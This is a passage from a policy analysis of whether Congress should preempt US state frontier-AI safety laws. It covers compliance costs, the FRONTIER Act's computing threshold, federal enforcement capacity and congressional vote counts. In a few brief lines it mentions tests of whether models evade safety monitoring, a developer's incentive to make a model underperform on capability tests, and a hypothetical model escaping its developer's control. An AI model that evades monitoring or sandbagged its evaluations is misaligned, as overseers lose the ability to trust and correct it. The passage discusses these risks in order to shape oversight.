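Michigan's pending bill would apply to developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on computing for all their models in the past year. It could cover a company too small for California's law. CSIS thinks Michigan may drop the spending test, as New York dropped a similar one.

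The laws are also similar because they require little. CSIS calls the measures that everyone accepts a "minimum common denominator." The low cost of following several mild laws is weak evidence of what companies would pay if one state passed a strict one.

### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

Companies subject to these laws helped write them. Anthropic published its framework while states were debating their bills and offered it as a model for legislation. Broadband Breakfast reported that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape New York's law and took part in the negotiations over Illinois's. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that OpenAI also influenced California's law.

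In March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws and proposed a voluntary framework in their place, according to Fortune (2025). When Congress didn't act, the company turned to the states. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes its campaign to win over a "critical mass" of them.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026), Chris Lehane of OpenAI set out what this "reverse federalism" should include. He preferred a national framework, but until one exists, he wanted states to agree on published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that adding much more would create a patchwork that diverts developers' resources from safety. He also wanted states to leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

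OpenAI's support for audits is some evidence that the company wasn't only trying to weaken the bills. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who is often critical of AI companies, told Politico that the support pleasantly surprised him.

OpenAI soon supported rules that went beyond the common template. In September, Lehane endorsed four more California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), including one to set up a process for designating organizations to assess AI risks and another to require AI auditors to register. He wrote that making state laws match "does not mean freezing requirements in place." OpenAI evidently thinks that at least a company of its size can afford some differences between state laws.

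*America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, a 2026 Fortune commentary, calls differing state laws a "manageable cost of doing business" for the largest companies but an "insurmountable barrier" for startups.

### Frontier developers and other companies

Few companies have to follow the frontier laws. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight fall under SB 53. CSIS, using a database of large models from the research group Epoch AI, found only two, OpenAI and xAI, that had trained a model above the computing threshold as of May 2026.

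The closest available figure for these costs comes from a rule proposed by the Biden administration that would have required companies with the most advanced models to file quarterly reports. The government expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. CCIA and other trade groups said this was far too low, and Rinehart cites one executive's estimate of up to $815,500 a year per company. The state laws class a developer as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, and even the executive's estimate is less than 0.2 percent of that amount.

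The state laws require more than quarterly reports, and nobody knows yet what an Illinois audit will cost. But the July version of the FRONTIER Act would require an annual audit too, so a uniform standard wouldn't save a developer that expense. The differences among the three laws probably add only a small cost, mostly for additional filings and lawyers' time.

The extra cost is probably much larger for other companies, both in total and relative to their size. It also varies by company. Most of the laws on deployers in MultiState's breakdown apply to one industry or use, so each business has to follow only a few. For example, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas limit the use of AI to deny health care, and an insurer could meet the main requirement in all three states by having a qualified person make every denial.

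A broad law in a large state would be more expensive. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of general laws against algorithmic discrimination in 2026. But *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents startups, reports that New York's Senate passed such a bill in June and sent it to the Assembly. The bill would require independent audits of high-risk systems. If it became law, many companies that have never trained a model would take on duties in New York that they don't have elsewhere.

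Better data on frontier developers' compliance costs should be available soon, because the New York and Illinois laws take effect a year after California's. If developers disclosed their compliance spending for 2026 and 2027, the increase would show roughly how much the New York and Illinois laws added. Audit fees under the Illinois law will begin in 2028.

Researchers would need to know how many hours and how much in legal fees a smaller company spends to comply with each additional state's laws after the first. They would also need a list of laws that no single product can satisfy at once, and of services that have left a state because of them. Trade groups could collect much of this from their own members. In CCIA's announcement of its December 2026 survey of state AI laws, Jones warns that inconsistent rules "can increase compliance costs" but gives no figure.

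## Whether federal oversight could replace what states would give up

A single standard might save companies money, but Congress also has to ask whether it would protect the public as effectively as the state laws it displaced. H.R. 9925, the July version of the FRONTIER Act, is the best test case. It would give federal officials more power over frontier developers than any state has, but much of that power depends on a computing threshold that is already out of date and on a department that may not want to use it.

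### Models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published data on the company's progress in training its models, in response to an OpenAI proposal about how to pace AI development (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. H.R. 9925 and the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois cover only models trained with more operations than that.

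Differences in counting don't explain this. H.R. 9925 counts both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the same rule in SB 53. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification on Twitter, Anthropic's figure also includes those later stages.

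Anthropic would probably still be a frontier developer, because training one model above the threshold is enough. A commenter on the LessWrong post guesses that Mythos and Fable, the company's most capable models, are above it. But most duties in the bill's text apply only to a developer's frontier models. Anthropic could release a Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without publishing a report on it. If someone stole the model's weights, the company would not have to tell the government. The Secretary of Commerce could not suspend the model under the bill's emergency powers either, unless Anthropic had derived it from a model already under an order.

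Companies would also lose out below the threshold, because the bill's limits on other federal action against dangerous models protect only frontier models. Those limits would make it harder to repeat the export-control order against Fable 5.

If a competitor learned to match Fable with 8 × 10^25 training operations and never used more than that to train a model, it would not be a frontier developer, however much it earned or spent, and the bill would not apply to it.

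The state laws miss the same models, so preempting them would not immediately reduce coverage. But states can fix this gap more easily. California's first yearly review of SB 53's definitions is due by January 1, 2027, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists the aim as covering developers "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development." Kaplan's disclosure is a good reason to recommend a lower threshold or a different test, and the legislature could adopt one in 2027.

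H.R. 9925 would let the federal Under Secretary for AI Security raise the threshold but not lower it. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to choose a level that captures the models presenting catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances let companies build a dangerous model with less computing, so meeting the requirement would often mean lowering the threshold. Congress could fix this by changing "increase" to "adjust." It has to correct the definition anyway, because the published text gives the threshold as "10✖26," which literally means 260 operations.

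The low computing figures also affect preemption, because on the narrower reading of section 9, states keep their power over models below 10^26. California could lower its threshold to 10^25 and keep requiring reports on most Claude models, while the federal rules covered a few of the largest models. Trahan might be content with that, but Obernolte and the industry presumably would not, since most of a developer's products could end up under state law.

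### Spending and capability as alternatives

A computing threshold has some advantages. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, credits California's computing and revenue thresholds with creating "a clear and narrow scope," although it says the definition could be better. For revising the definitions, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* favors tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify.

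Computing does well on the first two criteria and badly on the third. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outside estimates of how much computing Anthropic used were far too high. If specialist researchers get this wrong, a state attorney general who hasn't seen a company's records will struggle to prove that it crossed the threshold.

A spending test would be harder to avoid. H.R. 9925 already measures what companies spend on AI development, but only to sort those that have passed its computing test. Congress could instead cover any company that spends $1 billion in 36 months on developing general-purpose models. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of that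 presumably went to running models for customers, but the company would still be far above the threshold.

One advantage of a spending test is that a company knows its budget in advance and an accountant can check it afterwards. But the test would miss a developer that reached dangerous capabilities cheaply, for example by training on the outputs of someone else's model. It also doesn't show which of a large company's models need attention.

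Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. Kaplan's data show that other measures can be badly misleading. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than any of them but scored only 137, so a limit on loss could have blocked it while allowing the more capable o3.

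Kaplan would rather judge finished models, using a capability score and tests of whether they can evade safety monitoring. He also wants companies to measure how much AI is speeding up their research.

But a developer can't know a model's score before training it. The tests are also becoming less reliable, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, which evaluates AI models. And a company whose legal duties depended on a test would have a reason to make its model do badly on it.

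Congress could combine the two approaches. A company's spending would determine whether it must have a safety framework, and capability tests would determine which of its models need reports and outside assessment. A company would then know early that the law covered it, and a misleading test result might exempt one model but not the whole company. The computing threshold could remain as a backstop for developers that spend less.

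### The gap before federal duties begin

Section 9 has no start date, so it would take effect when the bill became law. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, and courts read section 9 to cover existing state laws, it would apply to those laws that day, before many of the federal duties began.

| Duty | Under state law | Under H.R. 9925 | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on each new frontier model | In force | July 1, 2027 | None |
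| Report incidents to the government | In force | When Commerce opens a reporting channel, due by December 28, 2027 | Up to 180 days |
| Report risks from internal use | In force | Every three months once Commerce opens a channel, also due by December 28, 2027 | Up to about nine months |
| Publish a safety framework | In force in California and New York | July 1, 2028 | One year |
| Hire an auditor to check compliance | Illinois, from January 1, 2028 | July 1, 2028 | Six months |
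| Assessment by a licensed IVO | None | One year after Commerce licenses the first suitable IVO | No state duty to lose |

The public wouldn't lose all of this protection in practice. Developers have already published frameworks to comply with California's law, and taking one down would be embarrassing. Section 9 also seems to leave states free to make companies follow a framework. But for a year, no government could punish a developer that stopped publishing updates to its framework, or require a company that had just crossed the threshold to publish one.

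The gap in incident reporting is shorter but more worrying. If a model escaped its developer's control in October 2027, the developer might have no duty to tell any government unless lives were in imminent danger.

The table also assumes that Commerce meets its deadlines, but most agencies missed theirs under Trump's executive order on state AI laws. If Commerce were late with its rules for frameworks, developers would still have to publish their frameworks after a year, but without minimum standards to meet.

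A delay in licensing IVOs would do more damage. The Commerce Department could indefinitely postpone the duty to retain one by never granting the first license. States could not fill the gap, because section 9 would bar them from requiring outside assessments of catastrophic risk. Someone could sue the department for failing to act, but the case could easily last longer than the delay it was meant to end.

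Congress could avoid most of this by delaying preemption of each state duty until its federal replacement is in place. California's incident-reporting rule, for example, would lapse on the day Commerce opened its own reporting channel. The delay would place very little extra burden on companies, since they would only have to keep following current state laws for a few more months.

### The Commerce Department's capacity and willingness

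In line with Bullock's hope of building federal expertise, the June draft would have funded CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. It would also have made the center a regulatory agency and moved it out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator.

The July bill authorizes no funding. The Under Secretary could charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Commerce would have to pay for everything else out of its existing budget or persuade Congress to provide more.

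The Under Secretary's office would need funding for a lot of work. In the first 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to write rules on safety frameworks, IVO licenses, and which changes to a model require a new report. After that, the office would have to review every incident report from a developer and settle disputes over redactions within 30 days. It would also need people who could evaluate a dangerous model quickly enough for the Secretary to stop it. CAISI's testers are the obvious candidates, but they already have other work.

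It is also unclear how much Commerce would want to do. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and could issue or withdraw an emergency order without the Under Secretary's agreement. According to Bullock, the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Some other Cabinet members began to take those concerns more seriously after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, but Lutnick had not publicly done so by July.

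The administration's view of mandatory rules is unclear. Its March framework left out the main duties in the state frontier laws, and Trump has dismissed the need for guardrails. After Mythos, however, the White House ordered a program in which the National Security Agency tests frontier models' hacking abilities before release. The program is voluntary, but Bullock reports that officials also considered requiring approval before release, like that for new drugs. Then in June, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

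This record suggests the administration would be willing to use emergency powers. There is much less evidence that it wants to license assessors and read safety frameworks year after year, though that work is the most likely to reveal a problem before it becomes an emergency.

Bullock answers that a law outlasts the officials who first carry it out. Even if Commerce did little at first, a later administration that took the risks seriously would have the authority it needed. This is a good point, especially since a new president takes office in January 2029, when the IVO requirement might barely have begun. But it is a better argument for creating the federal duties now than for ending the state ones at the same time.

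### Enforcement by state attorneys general

H.R. 9925 partly protects against federal neglect by letting state attorneys general sue developers. In some ways this would strengthen enforcement, because only three states have frontier laws for their attorneys general to enforce. Under the bill, attorneys general in states such as Texas and Ohio could sue too.

But a state attorney general must first opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, a state could argue that a letter to the department was enough to opt in, and a developer would argue that the state had no right to sue. Congress could remove the doubt by making a letter sufficient.

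Attorneys general would also depend on federal decisions after opting in. They could object that an IVO's published report hid too much, but the Under Secretary would decide whether they were right. A state case paused for a federal one could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding resolution. A lenient federal settlement might therefore end the state's case.

State enforcement could make up for a Justice Department too busy to sue, but not for weak rules or careless licensing by the Commerce Department.

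### What an audit would measure and who would pay for it

At the December panel, Schruers wanted lawmakers to define what an audit would measure. H.R. 9925 does this fairly clearly for its annual audit, which checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework. Schruers also suggested borrowing from the International Organization for Standardization, which would work well for this audit because an auditor can check documents and procedures against a written standard.

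It would work less well for an IVO, which has to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A company could follow every documented procedure and still release a model that helps people make weapons. The Reason Foundation notes that the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behavior, so the first IVOs would have to develop many of their own methods.

According to Keith, Fiefia told the panel that public support for mandatory audits seemed strong, but he was still looking for a way to prevent conflicts of interest. H.R. 9925 doesn't fully prevent them, because the developer would pay both its auditor and its IVO. Only a handful of companies are large enough to need an IVO, so an IVO could face a more immediate threat from losing one client than from losing its federal license.

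Congress could have developers pay into a common fund and let the Commerce Department assign an IVO to each of them. Private organizations would still do the assessments, which might satisfy Utah legislators who don't want a larger government. California has started more modestly by setting up a certification system for independent AI auditors, with a registry due by January 1, 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

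Butler asked whether existing federal agencies had the expertise and coordination to oversee AI. That is a reasonable doubt about a system in which Commerce would license assessors, the National Security Agency would test hacking abilities, and the Justice Department would bring lawsuits. But the states have the same problem, because developers will send incident reports to emergency-management offices in California and Illinois and to a financial regulator in New York, none of which had much reason to hire AI experts before these laws passed.

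### What only the federal government can do

Bullock thinks Illinois has only a small fraction of the federal government's capacity to regulate a complex industry across state lines, and he doubts that New York's financial regulator could supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. He adds that states lack routine access to classified intelligence, which may be the best evidence that a foreign government has stolen a model or that terrorists are using one, and that no state can order a company to stop offering a dangerous model nationwide.

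These are strong reasons to give the federal government emergency powers and expert staff, but weaker reasons to take disclosure and incident reporting away from the states, because a federal order to suspend a model would work just as well if California also received a report about the model. California might even notice something that Commerce had missed. Supporters of preemption can still object to the duplicated work, but there would be little of it.

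States might also give up laws they have not yet passed. On November 18, California announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If California turns those steps into law, Congress will have to compare H.R. 9925 with a state law stronger than SB 53.

Congress could get some of the missing evidence before it votes. Committees could ask each developer how much computing it used for every model it offers, which would show how many models fall below the threshold. They could also ask Commerce for CAISI's current budget and the number of employees who can evaluate a frontier model. H.R. 9925 would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs. But that office's first report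 would not be due until a year after the bill became law, when the states would already have lost their powers.

A two-year trial could test whether federal oversight would be an adequate replacement. Developers would send the same incident reports to the Commerce Department and to the states that already require them. State laws would stay in force during the trial, in case Commerce left the reports unread. Congress could then compare how often each government asked follow-up questions, found violations or got a company to fix a problem. If Commerce did clearly better, the states would have little reason to keep collecting the reports.

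## Bills, votes and other routes to a decision

A lower computing threshold, a trial period or any other fix to the FRONTIER Act would require a bill that passes both chambers and either avoids or survives a veto by President Trump. Democrats won large majorities in November 2026, but they will still need Republican votes for almost anything Trump opposes.

### The votes each side will have

By December 3, Democrats had won 260 House seats and Republicans 173 (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on December 12 (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026) puts the Democrats' Senate majority at 56 to 44, including Bernie Sanders and Angus King, two independents who sit with them.

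A bill needs a simple majority in each chamber to pass, but ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes. This means 41 senators can block most bills by keeping the debate open, which is called a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber.

| Stage | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democrats | Republicans needed if Democrats are united |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 to 262 | None |
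| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | None |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 to 262 | 28 to 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

For each Democrat who votes no, one more Republican must vote yes to end debate or override a veto. If six progressive senators opposed a bill because it preempted state laws, its sponsors would need ten Republican votes to end debate.

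The filibuster is probably a smaller obstacle than the veto. If Trump wants to sign a bill, its sponsors should be able to find the four Republican senators they need to break a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take eleven, plus about thirty House Republicans. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted to change the filibuster, challenged Chuck Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats and lost 38 to 12. Even if Van Hollen had won and ended the filibuster, Trump could still have vetoed any AI bill.

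A Trump veto stands unless both chambers override it. In the Senate, he could lose ten of the 44 Republicans and still have the 34 votes he needs. Congress overrode only one veto in his first term. He vetoed the annual defense bill in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal Section 230, and the House overrode him 322 to 87 and the Senate 81 to 13. Republicans will evidently defy him over a bill they consider essential, but few of them yet consider AI rules essential.

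He can also let a bill become law without his signature, which happens after ten days, not counting Sundays, if Congress is in session. He has called concerns about AI a hoax, so he might find this easier than signing or vetoing a popular safety bill.

Republicans would have a harder time passing a bill. Even with every Republican in favor, a preemption bill would need at least 43 House Democrats to pass and 16 Democratic senators to end debate. Its supporters would also have to get it to the House floor against the wishes of the Democratic leadership. A discharge petition would force a vote, but it needs 218 signatures, which would again require at least 43 Democrats. Only three Democrats sponsored H.R. 9925, the July version of the FRONTIER Act, and Lori Trahan has since moved away from its uniform standard.

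The election also removed Susan Collins of Maine, a Republican who had worked with Democrats on this subject and helped write the 2025 amendment that struck the moratorium. In January, Maine's senators will be King and Troy Jackson, a Democrat.

### Who will run the committees

Hakeem Jeffries of New York is poised to become Speaker (Curran, 2026, *Democrats Secure Largest House Majority of 21st Century*). As Speaker, he would largely control which bills reach the House floor. Committee chairs decide which bills leave committee, and a chair who dislikes a bill can decline to schedule a markup.

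Seniority usually counts most in choosing Senate chairs, according to Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*. By that measure, Maria Cantwell, whose framework emphasizes federal testing, would chair the Commerce Committee. In the House, Frank Pallone is the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, and Zoe Lofgren wants to lead the Science Committee. Both belong to the Democratic commission that rejected the June draft, so the sponsors of any successor to H.R. 9925 will need cooperation from people who opposed their first attempt.

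The Judiciary Committees would probably handle much of Trahan's planned bill on companies' liability for harm. Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island is seeking to chair the Senate committee, and Jenner & Block expects Jamie Raskin of Maryland to chair the House committee. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee, is in line to lead it, according to CBS News' *These Massachusetts Democrats are set to chair powerful congressional committees in 2027* (2026). The Rules Committee sets the terms of debate for most major bills, so it could keep a preemption amendment from reaching a vote.

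K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) notes that House committees usually reflect the balance of the whole chamber, which would give Democrats about three seats for every two held by Republicans. Most House chairs can issue subpoenas on their own. To issue one, the Senate Commerce Committee generally needs either the senior Republican's agreement or a vote, which Democrats should win. Either chamber could therefore compel developers to hand over their computing records if they refused.

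### Proposals for a new AI committee

Several Democratic senators want a select committee on AI. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan one in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado revived the idea during the leadership contest. In a November 19 letter to Schumer and Van Hollen, he said the committee could "complement the work of our other relevant committees" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). The next day, the Associated Press reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how to establish guardrails quickly (*Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026).

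Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Van Hollen answered with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers. He lost, but on December 7, Slotkin (2026), a Democratic senator from Michigan, also called for a joint committee, "with full power to pass laws" and oversee the industry. She cited what Congress did for nuclear energy in the 1940s.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946, could send bills directly to both chambers, which joint committees normally can't do. A similar body could reduce the number of committees that have to agree on an AI bill. But Cantwell and Pallone would have to give up some power, and committee chairs rarely do that willingly. A select committee that only held hearings would be much easier to create, but it would help much less in settling preemption because another committee would still have to write the bill.

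Neither Slotkin's statement nor Hickenlooper's letter mentions state law, although Hickenlooper wants a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" that includes outside evaluation of models. Senators can agree on a new committee without agreeing on preemption, which may be part of the committee's appeal.

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, are more concerned about how the committees work. They blame Schumer for conducting much of the Senate's AI work behind closed doors in 2023, when he was majority leader. Their advice to avoid closed hearings matters for preemption because a few words, such as "new substantive obligations," can decide which state laws survive, and state officials can't object to wording they haven't seen.

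### A separate AI bill

A standalone bill could contain any form of preemption, and members would have to defend their votes on it. A successor to H.R. 9925 would probably go to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees in the House and the Commerce Committee in the Senate.

A bill like Trahan's, which sets a federal minimum, could pass the House with Democratic votes alone, but it would need four Republican votes in the Senate and, most likely, Trump's signature. He would have little reason to sign it, because it would give companies new federal duties and leave stricter state laws in place. He might sign a bill that sets a uniform standard instead, if its duties were light, but many Democrats would vote against it, and Cantwell or Pallone might never schedule a markup.

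The House often passes bipartisan bills under a procedure called suspension of the rules, which limits debate, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. An AI bill that passed this way might also have enough votes in the House to override a veto, though some Republicans who supported it could change their votes after Trump vetoed it.

### Defense and spending bills

Congress has passed a defense bill every year since 1961, and these bills can include a lot of unrelated material. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, includes a State Department bill, a water projects bill and the Fix Our Forests Act. None of its nine divisions is devoted to AI regulation, although one section creates a pilot program for protecting data in AI systems. The division titles alone aren't enough to tell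 whether the bill affects state AI laws, because a preemption clause can be a single paragraph and the last division is called "Other Matters."

Republicans control both chambers until January 3, so adding preemption to a bill this month would be their last chance to enact it on their own terms. They have 53 senators, so they would need seven Democrats to end debate. After January, Democrats will lead the committees that negotiate the defense bill, so that bill will be better suited to passing federal safeguards than preemption. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment bank Raymond James, said Democrats could try to add AI regulation to bills that must pass each year, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal. Trump would then have to accept the AI provisions or veto a defense bill, as he did in 2020.

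Spending bills offer similar leverage, because parts of the government shut down if Congress and the president don't agree on funding. Both chambers have rules against making new policy in these bills but often find ways around them. A long preemption clause would be an awkward fit, and a ban on spending money for a particular purpose is much more common.

Democrats could try to protect state AI laws by barring the Justice Department from spending money on lawsuits against them. Since 2014 Congress has used a similar ban to keep the department from stopping states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws, even though marijuana remains illegal under federal law. A ban on AI lawsuits would have to be renewed each year, and it wouldn't stop a company from suing a state itself. But to block it, Trump would have to veto a spending bill and risk a shutdown, which is a harder choice than vetoing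 a separate bill.

### Budget reconciliation

Reconciliation avoids the filibuster, so in 2025 it looked like an obvious route to preemption. In 2027 it would help neither side very much, because Republicans can't start the process without a majority and Trump can veto any reconciliation bill Democrats pass.

The Byrd Rule would also keep a plain ban on state AI laws or a duty to publish a safety framework out of a reconciliation bill. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and a party with 60 votes wouldn't need reconciliation. Congress could use reconciliation to pay for federal AI testers or to offer states money with conditions attached, as Ted Cruz tried to do with broadband grants. But if Trump were willing to sign a bill funding AI oversight, its sponsors could probably get the funding through an ordinary spending bill.

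### Child safety and data centers

Bills on children and electricity costs are more likely to attract both parties. Schumer has made the cost of data centers a priority, and the White House framework also promised to protect households from that cost. Broadband Breakfast lists preemption and who pays for AI's infrastructure as the two main AI disputes before the new Congress.

A popular bill on electricity costs could include a preemption clause that members would oppose as a separate bill. Republicans might offer to vote for electricity protections in return for limits on state laws on frontier AI models. Democrats would have little reason to accept, because they could blame Republicans for blocking relief from high electricity costs. A preemption clause limited to data centers is more plausible, but it would not resolve the dispute over AI models.

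Child safety bills raise their own preemption dispute. In late 2025 House Republicans proposed a version of the Kids Online Safety Act that would have overridden state laws relating to the same subjects. A similar clause in a chatbot bill could displace the state laws that Republican legislators most want to keep. H.R. 9925 avoids this by protecting state laws for minors, so a member who combined the two subjects would have to specify which approach applied. A federal minimum seems the easiest compromise, since Republicans such as Doug Fiefia and many Democrats want states to keep their power in this area.

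### What each side can get by waiting

State AI laws stay in force if Democrats refuse to bring up a preemption bill or if Trump vetoes a bill that sets strict federal rules. Deadlock therefore suits Democrats whose main aim is to protect those laws. For supporters of preemption, delay becomes more harmful with each new state law.

Democrats who worry mainly about a catastrophe have more reason to make a deal, because they might get a federal emergency power by giving up some state reporting rules. In his letter, Hickenlooper adds a political reason to act, calling the period before the 2028 presidential election a "two-year audition" for his party.

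The largest developers may be in less of a hurry than their trade associations for Congress to preempt state laws. OpenAI has encouraged states to adopt similar laws, which could produce something close to a national standard without Congress. This approach would fail if California or New York passed a much stricter law, as California now says it intends to do.

The 2028 election could weaken either side's bargaining position. If Democrats win the presidency and Congress, supporters of preemption would lose the veto that now lets them resist strict federal rules. If Republicans win both, states could face another moratorium with little in return. Anyone unsure who will win therefore has some reason to settle before the election, although politicians tend to be optimistic about their own party's chances.

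Trahan's November revisions are early evidence for journalist Rebecca Kern's view that Democrats may demand more in 2027 than the July bill gave them. Democrats could demand that stronger state laws survive, as Trahan does, or accept the July bill's limits on states in return for much stronger federal oversight.

The second approach seems more likely to produce a law. A federal minimum denies Republicans most of what they wanted from the bargain, but a uniform standard could still appeal to some of them, even with a lower computing threshold, money for the Commerce Department and a delay in preemption until federal duties begin. It could also lose Trump's support, because he dislikes mandatory rules. Trahan may therefore be making an opening demand, or she may want a House vote that Democrats can campaign on even if the bill goes no further.

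### Forecasts

Forecasts differ on how likely Congress is to act. Reuters reported in November that any AI legislation faced "steep odds" while Trump was president. In the same article, Mills said "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate," because a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute thinks the veto favors a light federal law, which he hopes will preempt state laws.

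These forecasts concern different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. Mills would be right if Congress passed a bill on model testing that left state laws alone. Londono would be right only if Congress passed a law that also displaced state rules, which is considerably less likely. Smith predicts a federal standard alongside a surviving patchwork of state laws, which is close to what a federal minimum would produce.

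A crisis is the hardest part to forecast. An AI-assisted attack that killed many people could easily change the votes of thirty House Republicans and eleven senators. It could also lead Congress to write a law in two weeks, with too little attention to the preemption clause. Texts already drafted would have a large advantage, and H.R. 9925 is the most complete bipartisan one available.

### Polls and campaign money

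Voters want AI regulation. According to Hickok and Rotenberg, more than half of midterm voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their choice. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

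These numbers put pressure on Trump, whose view of guardrails is far from the public's. They are much weaker evidence of opinion on preemption, because someone who wants guardrails could support a uniform standard, a federal minimum or a California law. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, so a voter angry about an electricity bill would count the same as one worried about biological weapons. It would be more useful to ask people whether they would give up their own state's rules for federal ones, and whether their answer would change if the federal rules were weaker.

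Campaign money went to both sides. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favors a national standard, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Brad Carson, who opposed the June draft on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, helped found Public First Action.

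The spending shows that AI companies disagree about regulation and think Congress is worth influencing. It is poor evidence of what voters think about preemption, because the groups involved often back likely winners and run advertisements on other subjects. It may have more effect on legislators, since a member who expects a well-funded opponent has a reason to avoid a vote on preemption, and deadlock keeps state laws in force.

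### Lawsuits under the executive order

Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. His December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge them in court. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) identified California as the hardest hit, because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

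The order itself doesn't cancel any state law. Alan Butler's group, EPIC, argues that no president or agency can do so, and Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since the order. The Supreme Court's decision in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) supports EPIC's argument about presidents. President George W. Bush had directed state courts to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice, and the Supreme Court held that his memorandum could not override Texas law without authority from Congress or a binding treaty.

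The task force therefore has to persuade judges that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. The order suggests arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court let stand a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of closely confined pigs, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states.

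California lost *National Meat Association v. Harris* in 2012 mainly because Congress had expressly preempted state slaughterhouse rules, while the challengers in 2023 had no such statute to rely on. A preemption clause would likewise help AI developers far more than a general complaint about California's influence.

Free speech arguments are a more serious threat to laws that require disclosure. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they dealt with content such as hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that requiring it to publish a safety framework similarly forces it to speak about a controversial subject. California would reply that it is asking for facts about a product's safety. If the developer won, H.R. 9925 would face the same problem, since the First Amendment also applies to Congress.

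The Justice Department's lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 act seemed likely to test the administration's case, but the state replaced the act before any court ruled. The lawsuit may have added to the pressure on legislators, who had already postponed the act.

### Agency rules and broadband grants

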